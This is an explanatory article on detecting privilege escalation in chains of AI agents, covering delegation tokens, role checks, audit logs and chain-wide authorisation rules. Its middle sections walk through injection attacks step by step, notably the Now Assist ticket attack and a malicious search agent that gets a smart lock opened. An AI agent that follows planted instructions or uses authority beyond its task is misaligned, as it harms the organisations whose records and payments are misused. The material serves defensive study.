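# Detecting privilege escalation in chains of AI agents with access control, API gateways and security logs

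## Agents, delegation and the controls around them

Privilege escalation means getting a system to do something that one's own permissions do not allow. A clerk who is only allowed to read invoices but finds a way to pay them has escalated their privileges. Companies now give work like this to AI agents, which pass parts of it on to other agents, so the program that requests a payment may be two or three steps removed from the person who started the job. The system that carries out the request usually checks and records only that last program.

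In such a chain each control can do its job correctly and still approve an escalation. The last agent holds a genuine credential, its role permits the payment, and the log holds a true record of both. What would give the escalation away is who asked first, or whose words prompted the request, and that information is either missing from the request or present in it and ignored. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove a version of this for logs: two incompatible accounts of which actions belonged to which grant of authority can fit exactly the same records. (It is a proof that the ambiguity can arise, and gives no measure of how often it does.)

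### Agents and tool calls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and other software carries it out. Its usual parts are the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

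A model by itself only produces text, and it acts through tool calls. The surrounding program describes the available tools to the model. The model then writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments, and the program runs the request and adds the result to the text from which the model picks its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, counts any model request that causes an outside system to read, write, send or compute something as a tool invocation. Reading belongs on that list because an agent that opens an inbox adds text written by strangers to the text that guides its next action.

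An orchestrator is an agent that receives a task, splits it up and passes parts to other agents, which act as its sub-agents. Some orchestrators create sub-agents for a single subtask. Others use standing agents, which have their own credentials and may belong to another department. Standing agents matter most for privilege escalation because they can have permissions that the person making the request lacks.

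A principal is any person, agent or service whose identity and permissions a system can check. The originating user is the person whose request started the chain, and the last actor is the agent or service that makes the final request to the system that carries it out. The delegation chain is the ordered list of principals through which authority passed from the originating user to the last actor. In real deployments, delegation between agents can also branch and merge.

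In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text that a language model will treat as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't access the system directly but puts the text in an email, web page or document that an agent will later read. The attack works because current models enforce no boundary between the instructions and the data in a prompt, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

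### Permissions, tokens, gateways and logs

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that principal may do what it asks. A payment system can verify that a request comes from the company's payment agent and still have no information about whether the agent should make this payment for this person.

A permission is the right to perform an operation on an object, such as releasing payments from a given account. Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to roles and roles to principals, so an administrator can give a new treasurer one role instead of forty separate permissions. RBAC is static when those assignments do not depend on the current task.

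Programs usually send an access token with each request instead of a password. An authorisation server issues the token, commonly under the OAuth 2.0 standard. The token's scope lists what its holder may do. Scopes tend to be coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, which permits sending mail but does not specify the recipient, the task or the person who wanted the mail sent. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them.

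An application programming interface (API) is the set of commands through which one program can use another, and an API gateway is a server that stands in front of such interfaces. In *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) describe how a gateway handles each request. The gateway matches the request to the command the caller wants, applies the policy for that command (checking credentials, say, or limiting the rate of calls) and forwards the request to a running copy of the service. They also note that programs inside an organisation often call one another directly. A handover between two of a company's own agents may therefore never pass through a gateway.

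An audit log records events in a system, typically with the actor, action, resource, outcome and time. Each system keeps its own log, and a security information and event management (SIEM) system brings them together. NIST's glossary describes a SIEM tool as an application that gathers security data from many components and presents it through a single interface. Security teams use a SIEM to search the logs and to raise alerts when an event matches a rule, but it can find only what the logs contain.

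### Delegation and impersonation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a service holding a user's access token can exchange it for a new one suited to the backend system it calls next. The standard distinguishes between impersonation and delegation, two ways a token can represent an agent calling a service on a user's behalf.

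An impersonation token names only the user, so the receiving system cannot tell the agent from the person. A delegation token keeps the user as the subject and also identifies the agent, in a separate field called `act`, for "actor". If a clerk named Ana works through an agent named O, Ana is the subject of either token, but O appears only in the delegation token, as the actor. If O's token is then exchanged for another agent's, the server can nest O inside the new agent's `act` field, and so on down the chain, but the standard forbids the receiving system to use those earlier actors in an access decision.

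The kind of token a company gets depends on how it has configured the exchange. The request must include a token for the user. A token for the agent is optional, but without it the exchange can produce only an impersonation token. Even when the request includes the agent's token, the authorisation server decides whether to issue a token that names both the user and the agent.

Jones and colleagues mention in passing that a principal acting on its own behalf uses neither delegation nor impersonation. This situation causes much of the trouble with agents. The token names the agent and no user. Under impersonation the user's own limits at least still apply, but when an agent calls under its own identity, the agent's limits apply instead, whoever made the request.

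The usual principle for delegating authority safely is attenuation, which means narrowing authority at each handover so that no delegate holds more than its delegator gave. The counterpart in the logs is a delegation identifier, a value that software attaches to every event to show which grant of authority it happened under. Neither is settled practice for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking the public how to handle "on behalf of" delegation and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation in their February NIST draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

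### The confused deputy

The underlying fault is much older than language models. In 1988 Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (Hardy called the story nearly true, having changed inessential details.)

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also set it to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned that file's name and gave it to the compiler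 as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's license, which was valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Nothing had malfunctioned, and Hardy found a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. A special rule for BILL would protect only one of several sensitive files, and every new file would need another rule. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and its licence, and when it asked to open a file, it had no way to indicate which authority it was using.

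Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it.

A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent in this position. The company has given the agent broad access to financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because these actions happen under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs look legitimate and the company detects the attack late.

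Agents are in some ways more vulnerable than Hardy's compiler, because an agent can take its instruction from a sentence in a document, whereas the compiler's user had to type the name of the billing file into a command. David C argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a confused model can reach and accept that some risk will remain.

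### One payment, three histories

The examples from here on use an invented company. Its orchestrator, O, acts with the permissions of the user it is serving. A mail agent, M, fetches messages and returns their text to O. A payment agent, P, has its own role, payments-operator, and may release up to $50,000. When O asks P for a payment, P sends the request to the payment system under its own identity.

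In case A, the clerk Ana may read invoices but not pay them. She gets O to ask P to pay a supplier $48,200. O could not make this payment with Ana's permissions, but P can make it with its own.

In case B, the treasurer Ben, who is authorized to make payments, asks O only for a summary of the day's supplier mail. One of the messages that M returns contains an instruction to settle an invoice at once. O treats the instruction as part of its task and asks P to pay the same $48,200 to the same account.

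In case C, Ben really does ask for the payment, and O passes the request to P.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originating user | Ana, clerk | Ben, treasurer | Ben, treasurer |
| May this user pay? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What the user asked for | The payment | A summary of the mail | The payment |
| Source of the payment instruction | Ana | Supplier's email | Ben |
| Last request and result | P, payments-operator, $48,200, allowed | P, payments-operator, $48,200, allowed | P, payments-operator, $48,200, allowed |

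In Case A, escalation by the caller route, the originating user lacks a permission that a later agent in the chain holds. In Case B, escalation by the content route, text from an outsider steers an agent working for a user who does hold the permission. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise test for each. The test for the caller route represents permissions as links between users, agents and resources. The attack occurs when the agent has a link to the resource and the user has none, as when an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary.

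Their test counts an agent's action as indirect prompt injection if the agent was following an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. Both conditions are needed because the first alone would also flag harmless cases, such as an agent that cooks from a website's recipe and follows its oven temperature.

Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" only for the caller route. Surapani and colleagues also use it for the content route, and their example is close to case B: a user authorises a summary of invoices, a message in the inbox asks for a payment, and a finance sub-agent executes it with a valid credential. The wider usage seems better, since in case B whoever wrote the email lacks authority but still gets to use P's.

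Detecting the two routes, however, requires different evidence. A check on Ana's permissions would stop case A, but the same check on Ben would let case B through because he is allowed to pay. Telling B from C requires knowing where the instruction came from, which is harder to establish. Siu and colleagues treat this as an ideal that real defences can only approximate, because a model's output doesn't show which part of its input led to an action.

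The payment system has neither fact. A gateway in front of it receives P's valid token, finds a role that permits payments and an amount under the limit, and forwards the request. The log then records P, payments-operator, $48,200 and "allowed". O's own log may well contain Ana's name, but unless the two entries share some value, an investigator has to match them by time, which becomes guesswork when O is handling several jobs at once. The timestamps and request numbers of the three payments will differ, but they don't show who was entitled to what. A rule that uses only the identity, role and amount in the last request must therefore treat all three payments the same way, so if it blocks Ana's payment, it also blocks the one Ben wanted.

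## How a request gains authority as it passes between agents

In case A, Ana's request reaches O with a clerk's permissions and reaches the payment system with a payments operator's permissions, although nobody broke into any system. An investigator who suspects escalation looks for the point where the permissions changed, and then for a record that shows the change. The table lists four places to look. Most of the traces in the last column become visible only when someone compares records from two or more systems.

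| Route | Who starts it | Where authority rises | What approves it | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker caller, stronger agent | A user or agent with few permissions | At the handover to an agent that acts under its own role | The role check on the last actor | A privileged action that the originating user had no permission to take |
| Outside text | Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it | When an agent working for a privileged user treats the text as part of the task | The permission checks on both the agent and its user | An action unrelated to the task, soon after the agent read someone else's text |
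| Sub-agent with excess authority | Whoever manages to steer the sub-agent | When the sub-agent receives its permissions | A role, or a decision made at start-up | A sub-agent using a permission its task did not need |
| Stolen or reused token | A thief, or an agent that should not have the token | When the token leaves its proper holder | The token check at the gateway or service | One token in use by two agents, or a call that matches no task |

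One agent can also raise another's authority by editing its configuration, as Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* demonstrates. In that case, the evidence is a changed settings file.

### A weaker caller using a stronger agent

The caller route takes no technical skill, since Ana only has to ask. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, attributes part of the problem to training. Developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them, and a message from another agent arrives as a prompt like any other. The receiving agent therefore tends to treat it as an instruction that someone has already approved.

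The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example in which the caller also destroys evidence. A company lets an agent write across the file system so that it can install software patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it. The log cleanup looks like routine maintenance, but it removes the records an investigator would normally check. The remaining evidence is the agent's record of the prompt, if the company keeps one where the agent cannot write.

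To confirm a case like Ana's, an investigator has to connect the user in the orchestrator's log to the action in the last system's log, then look up what that user was allowed to do at the time. Current permissions can be misleading because Ana may have become a treasurer since then.

### Outside text: the Now Assist case

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. The agents in Now Assist, its set of AI features, can find and call one another even if nobody has put them into a common workflow. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of research at the security company AppOmni, described how someone could exploit this with an ordinary help-desk ticket.

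Costello placed several of ServiceNow's stock agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One of them reads incident tickets and summarises them in order to categorise them. Another can read, create and update records across a whole family of tables. Costello also created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

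1. The low-privileged user filed a ticket. Its description field held instructions for any agent that read it: fetch the description of a certain restricted ticket, copy it into this one, and look for another agent to help if necessary.
2. The administrator gave the categorising agent its usual job on the new ticket, a harmless request.
3. The agent read the description and treated the instructions as conditions for finishing the job. The platform searched for an agent that could carry them out and brought in the record-management agent.
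4. That agent read the restricted ticket and wrote its contents into the low-privileged user's ticket.
5. The low-privileged user, who owned that ticket, could now read them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout, and its access rules would have stopped the user from opening the restricted ticket directly. In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role and email out the contents of records.

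Three default settings let the agents work together in this way. Both language models that customers could choose supported agent discovery, which lets agents find one another. The platform automatically grouped agents deployed to the same channel into one team, and it marked each agent as discoverable on publication. An administrator could therefore connect a harmless agent to a powerful one without deciding to.

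The attack also required the tools to run without human approval. In supervised mode, the administrator would have seen a proposed edit to a ticket that only needed categorising, and could have refused it. A system property, `sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override`, cancels supervision for every tool of an agent that has at least one autonomous tool. It is off by default, so an investigator who finds it on should find out who changed it and when.

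ServiceNow told AppOmni that these behaviours were intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks. Costello agreed, telling The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but ServiceNow confirmed how the agents behave. The disagreement is mostly about who has to act. Costello showed that the attack works in a test set-up, but not how many customers run a combination of agents that would permit it.

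### An attacker outside the delegation chain

The delegation chain in this case runs from the administrator to the categorising agent to the record-management agent, and does not include the low-privileged user. Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, unless someone configures them otherwise, so both agents had the administrator's rights. The administrator was entitled to read the restricted ticket, so every permission check returned the correct result.

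Running agents with the user's own rights is the obvious fix for case A, but it made the ticket attack worse, because the agents followed the hostile text with the rights of whichever user had sent them to read it. If the person handling the hostile ticket had not been able to open the restricted one, the agents could not have copied it.

The attacker appears in the records as the author of a field that an agent read. For the content route, an investigator therefore needs to know what text the agents read before the privileged action and who wrote it. The destination of the data is another clue. Here the contents of a restricted record ended up in a record that a much less privileged person could open, and that person had also written the text that triggered the copying.

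Costello recommends comparing the original task with the tools the agents then used. That would work well here, because categorising a ticket should not involve rewriting its description. But the comparison can miss some attacks, as Ji, Wu and colleagues found when they attacked a defence called CaMeL (*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, 2026). CaMeL uses one language model to plan the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone and another to process text that may be hostile, so that this text cannot add a step to the plan.

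In their test, a homeowner asked an agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added text to that message that substituted a different ID. The agent took only the two steps the task required, reading the message and granting access, but it gave access to the wrong person. Comparing the task with the tools used would have revealed nothing wrong. In the invented company, the equivalent would be a payment that Ben did request, sent to an account number from a tampered email. An investigator should therefore check where the values in a tool call came from, as well as whether the call belonged to the task.

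### An impersonation flaw in the same platform

AppOmni also found an ordinary software vulnerability in ServiceNow's AI platform, CVE-2025-12420, which is easy to confuse with the ticket attack. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, someone who had not logged in could have impersonated a legitimate user and acted in that user's name. The flaw lay in how the platform linked accounts and authenticated people, and the UAE Cyber Security Council warned that attackers could have used it to bypass single sign-on and multi-factor authentication. CyberScoop gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10, while the council gives it as 9.8.

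ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October 2025 in most of the instances it hosts, and supplied patches to customers who run their own. It said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before then. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January and lists the affected versions of the Now Assist AI Agents and Virtual Agent API components.

If an attacker had used the impersonation flaw, the logs would show a user who had done nothing. A username logged on an affected version before the patch is therefore weak evidence of who acted. In the ticket attack, the logs correctly identify the user who made a request. The patch does not prevent this attack, which depends on settings that ServiceNow considers correct, so a fully updated instance may still be vulnerable.

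### A search agent and a smart lock

All the agents in the ticket attack were ServiceNow's own. Ji and colleagues showed what can happen when one agent is hostile, using AIOS-AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together in which a message from one agent goes to all the others.

A user of this system installs a web browser application from a third-party repository, and it comes with a search agent. In the agent's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user cannot see, the developer tells it to ask the smart-lock agent to open the front door before searching for anything. The next time the user runs a search, the search agent broadcasts this request, and the lock agent, which is trustworthy and was already in the house, unlocks the door. The search agent gets the door unlocked without having access to the unlocking tool.

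Ji and colleagues got the same result without a malicious developer by planting the instruction in content that a harmless search agent retrieved. The attack also worked without broadcasting, on a version of the MetaGPT framework in which agents message one another directly.

If the user is the householder, a check on the originating user would have passed, because householders may open their own front doors. The search agent has no right to unlock the door, so a check on it would have failed. In that respect, the smart-lock attack is easier to catch than the ticket attack, where both agents had borrowed an administrator's rights. But agents delegate because other agents can do things they cannot, so a rule that blocked every request for a tool the sender lacks would stop both this attack and a large share of legitimate work.

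Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. The unlocked door and case B meet that definition. Read literally, it does not cover case A, because Ana asked for a payment. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum set of actions is often unknown in advance.

### Sub-agents with more authority than the task needs

Suppose Ben asks O for the total of this month's invoices, and O creates a sub-agent to add them up. The sub-agent only needs to read one folder, but if O passes on all of Ben's permissions, including the one to release payments, the sub-agent can release payments too. No one has escalated privileges yet, and perhaps no one will, but a malicious instruction in one of the invoices would now reach an agent that can pay. *OWASP ASI03*, a glossary entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, calls this kind of delegation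 un-scoped privilege inheritance.

Whoever sets up a standing agent can also give it more access than it needs. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Excess permissions do not show up in an activity log until something uses them. Comparing the permissions each agent holds with those it has used is more informative.

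A request can also gain authority when an agent relies on an outdated permission check. In another of the Directorate's hypothetical cases, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that handles customer support tickets, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. The agent keeps relying on its stored authorisation decisions and calls sensitive account-management functions without the fresh check that each should have needed. The attacker then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The approval in the log is real but predates the attack, so a long gap between an authorisation decision and the action that relies on it is worth investigating.

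Reid and colleagues add two variants that arise only where agents can create other agents. In the first, an agent that lacks a permission may configure and launch a sub-agent to take the forbidden action for it. The sign is a new sub-agent whose first significant action is one its creator lacked permission to do. In the second, a supervising agent stops while its sub-agents keep running, and they may go on acting with authority that nobody oversees. Their log entries will continue after the supervisor's last entry.

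### Stolen and reused tokens

A thief with a valid token may not need the agents at all. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a chatbot integration, to reach more than 700 organisations, according to Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03*. If someone stole P's token and called the payment system directly, the payment system would log the usual entry (P, payments-operator, allowed), but O would log nothing. A payment with no corresponding task in O's log therefore deserves attention, even when every field in the payment's own log entry is normal.

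Tokens can also spread among agents without being stolen. Sotiropoulos (2026) explains in *Agentic Security* that tokens turn up in an agent's context, memory or tool outputs, and that agents often reuse them. In his example, a coding assistant has a powerful token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects, and the token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handover. An attacker then sends the second agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to make a private project public or delete it.

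An agent's memory can produce the same effect by accident. If O stored a token while serving Ben and used it an hour later while serving Ana, Ana would get Ben's permissions without asking for them. The evidence would be a call in Ana's session that carries a token from Ben's.

These traces depend on each agent having its own credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that keys are easier to steal when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Sharing also weakens the evidence, because a service account used by six agents will normally appear in six places. Reid and colleagues point out that an investigator may then be unable to trace an action to any accountable person. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may not help much either, because the thief is using an identity whose activity the software already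 treats as normal.

### Where OWASP puts these attacks

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026 on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The third entry, ASI03 (Identity and Privilege Abuse), gives security teams a shared name for much of this problem. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes it as an agent inheriting more authority than it should have, through stored credentials, inherited roles or permissions that nobody meant to delegate. That description fits the token and sub-agent routes well. The entry also covers the caller route, since PointGuard AI lists among the entry's patterns a low-privilege agent that relays valid-looking instructions to a high-privilege one.

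The content route mostly falls under a different entry. In their post introducing the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) put hidden prompts that turn an assistant into a channel for leaking data under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack. Forged messages between agents have their own entry, ASI07. OWASP has since added a guide for builders and defenders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (10 November 2026), which covers identity and access controls for systems with one or more agents.

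The Now Assist case belongs under both ASI01 (goal hijacking) and ASI03 (privilege abuse), because outside text hijacked an agent's goal and the damage was done with the administrator's authority. A security team that allows one category per incident might file it under goal hijacking, and a later search for privilege abuse would miss it. It is safer to record separately where the instruction came from and whose authority was used to carry it out.

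## What role-based access control checks, and rules that check the whole chain

A static role check has three inputs: the last actor, the action and the resource. As a function:

```
RBAC(actor, action, resource)
  = allow   if the actor holds a role that includes this action on this resource
  = deny    otherwise
```

In cases A, B and C, the payment system evaluates this for P and a $48,200 release from the company's account. P's role covers releases up to $50,000, so the system allows it each time. To tell the cases apart, the company must give the check another input or arrange its agents so that the requests differ.

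Roles suit ordinary software better than agents because ordinary software makes predictable requests. A payroll program, for example, makes the same few kinds of request every month. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that roles assume code will behave as the role's designers expected. An agent may not, because it chooses its requests as it works.

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that even if nobody could trick an agent with hostile text, companies would still have to work out whose authority each agent carries. Case A supports this, since Ana asked openly and no agent misread anything.

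### The formal condition for a confused deputy

Siu and colleagues write their test for the caller route as a formula, in which R is the set of all permissions, each one a pair of a principal and a resource. The attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and

```
(user, resource) is not in R,  but  (agent, resource) is in R
```

Of cases A, B and C, only A meets the condition, so one extra input, the originating user, is enough to identify it.

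*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) spells out the causal part. In its definition the user must also send the deputy a request, and the deputy must use the privilege as a consequence. (Ana's request reaches P through O, so "send" has to include relayed requests.)

Both definitions are too broad to use directly as blocking rules. In normal use, a user who is not allowed to write to the statistics file runs Hardy's compiler, and the compiler writes to that file. The user lacks the permission, the compiler has it, and the request caused the action, yet Hardy and his colleagues built the compiler to do this. The definitions leave out whether the service's owner meant to offer that action to that caller.

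Detecting Case B requires Siu and colleagues' separate condition for indirect prompt injection, which is met when the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task. A role table does not record where an instruction came from or whether an action serves the user's task.

The next table shows how five rules treat the three payments. It also covers a legitimate step in which P, before paying, looks up the payee in a fraud list that neither Ana nor Ben may read.

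| Rule | Case A | Case B | Case C | P's fraud-list lookup | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static role of the last actor | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Cannot separate identical requests |
| Intersection of permissions along the chain | Block | Allow | Allow | Block | No service can do more than its callers |
| Attenuated grant for the task | Block | Block, if the grant covers only the task | Allow | Allow, under a capability of P's own | Someone must write the grant before the agent has a plan |
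| Attributes (user, task, amount) | Block | Block, if the task record is reliable | Allow | Allow, with a separate rule | The attributes need a source outside the model |
| Labels on agents and data | Allow, unless users have labels too | Block | Allow | Allow | Blocks legitimate work that starts from outside text |

### Intersecting everyone's permissions

The simplest rule for a whole chain allows an action only if every principal in the chain could have taken it:

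```
allow   if every principal in the delegation chain holds (action, resource)
```

Ana cannot release payments, so the rule blocks case A. In case B the chain is Ben, O and P. Ben and P are both allowed to pay, and O is acting with Ben's permissions, so the rule lets the payment through. The mail agent M supplied the text that caused the payment, but M is not in the chain because no authority passed through it.

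The rule also blocks P's fraud-list lookup, because Ben may not read the list. The company could give Ben access, but that would widen his permissions just to satisfy a security rule. Hardy anticipated this problem when he warned that anyone trying to fix the compiler without capabilities must remember that the statistics file needs protection too. Under intersection, the compiler could write its statistics only if every user could write to that file, and then any user could overwrite it. Such cases are common because much of what services do is perform, under controlled conditions, actions that their users may not perform directly.

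Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing for each request whether to use its own authority or the user's. The compiler could then open its statistics file under its own authority and the debugging file under the user's, so a user's request to overwrite the billing file would fail. But some of Tymshare's programs soon needed more than two authorities, some of which had nothing to do with files. The rule for opening a file had also become hard to follow, with fourteen ANDs and ORs when Hardy last wrote it down.

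Java later built a version of intersection, known as stack inspection, into its runtime. When code attempted a sensitive operation, the runtime walked back through the functions that had called it and required each one to have the permission. Trusted code could mark a block as privileged, which ended the walk there, so a library could write to its own log on behalf of a caller who had no access to that log. P could mark its fraud-list lookup as privileged and leave the payment unmarked. The marking has to be in P's ordinary code, because if the model could choose when to apply it, text that the model had read could cause it to do so.

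Stack inspection ignores functions that have already returned, even when their results determine what happens next. In 2003 Martín Abadi and Cédric Fournet proposed history-based access control, which takes into account all the code that has run so far. In case B, M has returned its text and dropped out of the chain, so a stack-style check allows the payment. A history-style check still counts M, which has no permission to pay, and blocks the payment. It would also block a payment Ben requested from O if the invoice had arrived by email, because M would have fetched the invoice.

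*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes several current systems that apply rules to an agent's history. Some match patterns in a graph of which agents and tools have interacted, and others check the order of events or where a value came from. These systems can enforce a rule only across calls that the monitor observes. Tallam describes one such system, by Palumbo and colleagues, that raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93%.

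Checks on the originating user's permissions also have to be current. Reid and colleagues say that when someone's permissions change during a long task, the change must interrupt the agents working on it. If Ben stops being treasurer at noon, a check made at 9 a.m. should not authorise a payment at 3 p.m.

### Narrowing authority at each handover

Attenuation starts from a grant, a statement of what an agent may do for this task, and lets each delegator pass on only part of what it holds:

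```
grant to P  is within  grant to O  is within  the user's authority
allow   if the grant to P covers this action, on this resource, under these conditions
```

The rule blocks case A because Ana has no payment right to pass on to O or P. This works only if the payment system requires P to use the grant that came with the request. If the system still accepts P's standing role, the grant doesn't limit what P can do.

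Case B depends on what Ben gave O. If O received all of Ben's permissions, a payment grant to P is a proper narrowing of O's authority, and the payment goes through. If O received only the right to read and summarise today's mail, it has no payment right to pass on. The narrow first grant therefore stops case B, and the rule against widening only prevents later agents from exceeding that grant.

Capabilities also avoid the false denials that intersection causes. P can use its own capability to look up the fraud list and the one derived from Ben's grant to pay. Hardy proposed the same solution for a compiler.

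The difficult part is writing the first grant. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent often receives authority before its plan is complete, and may discover that it needs another tool only after reading a document. Some systems choose permissions by comparing each permission's description with that of the task. Cryptography can then stop later agents from widening the grant, but it can't correct a first grant that was too broad.

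*Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists conditions that a grant can carry. It may apply only in a certain context, such as inside the corporate network. It may allow a fixed number of further handovers, or require approval from several people. For case C, Ben's grant might cover one payment of up to $48,200 to one supplier, today, with at most two handovers. Narrow grants can greatly reduce what an attacker gains by taking over an agent: in a simulation by Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, they cut the number of actions open to a compromised sub-agent from 8,100 to an average of 1.5. (Both work for a company that sells this kind of control.)

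Attenuation compares each grant with its parent but does not add up the grants given to different agents. In Wei and Xiong's example, two agents may each make one purchase, so together they can make two. If O has a limit of $50,000 and gives two sub-agents $48,200 each, both grants are narrower than O's, but together they allow $96,400. Wei and Xiong propose a shared budget from which an agent must reserve money before spending it. They prove that this keeps total spending within the limit, provided two agents cannot reserve the same money at the same time. They have not measured this in a working deployment.

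### Rules that use the user, task and amount

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides from facts about the people, agents, action and circumstances involved. A rule for the invented company could be:

```
allow   if the last actor holds payments-operator
        and the originating user may release payments
        and the recorded task is a payment to this payee
        and the amount is no more than the task specifies
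```

Case A fails on the second line and case B on the third, while case C passes. This check is therefore the most direct way to get all three right, but only if the recorded task is reliable. If O's model writes the task record after reading the day's mail, the email in case B can influence the record as easily as it influenced the payment. The record has to come from what Ben typed or approved, and software must lock it before any outside text reaches the model.

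Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, makes this a general requirement: no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly. His control, ScopeGate, checks each proposed tool call in ordinary code before it runs:

1. The tool must be on the policy's list.
2. Restricted arguments, such as the receiving account, must have approved values.
3. The amount must be a real number between zero and the ceiling.
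4. Where the policy requires it, the call must have a key that prevents a repeated request from paying twice.
5. ScopeGate denies anything that fails a step or causes an error.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 hand-built attempts to get around it. A model then attacked it for 40 rounds, using the reason for each refusal to revise its next attempt. The model made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate blocked them all. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls, but a control that wrongly blocked one legitimate call in five would still pass such a test about a tenth of the time. An earlier prototype had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that a simple comparison with the ceiling did not catch.

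This list of checks does not include the originating user or the task. Cases A, B and C have the same payee and amount, so ScopeGate would treat them alike and allow all three if the supplier is on the approved list. But it would stop the variant in which Ben asks for a payment and a tampered email supplies a different account number, provided the new account is not on the list.

Siu and colleagues discuss a similar attack, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. They count it as a security violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet their combined formula allows an instruction from an outside source whenever the resulting action serves the user's task, so it would allow this one, since buying the ingredients serves the task. For payments, it is safer to treat any card choice that doesn't come from the user as a violation, as they do in the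 example.

Many agent frameworks leave such checks to developers. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them can limit which tools an agent may use, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. A reviewer who finds a well-maintained list of permitted tools should therefore still ask whether anything checks values such as the payee.

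Checking each call separately can miss an attack spread across several calls. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into subtasks that are each harmless but together break the security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios.

### Labels on agents and data

In mandatory access control, a central policy applies to labels that ordinary users and agents cannot change. Ji and colleagues built such a system for agents, called SEAgent. It labels each tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. It also gives agents and document databases a trust label. As the agents work, SEAgent records in a graph who passed information to whom, and it checks for forbidden paths before each tool call. One policy blocks any path from untrusted outside content to a moderately or highly sensitive tool that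 changes something. Another blocks paths from an untrusted agent to any tool above low sensitivity, however many trusted agents lie between them.

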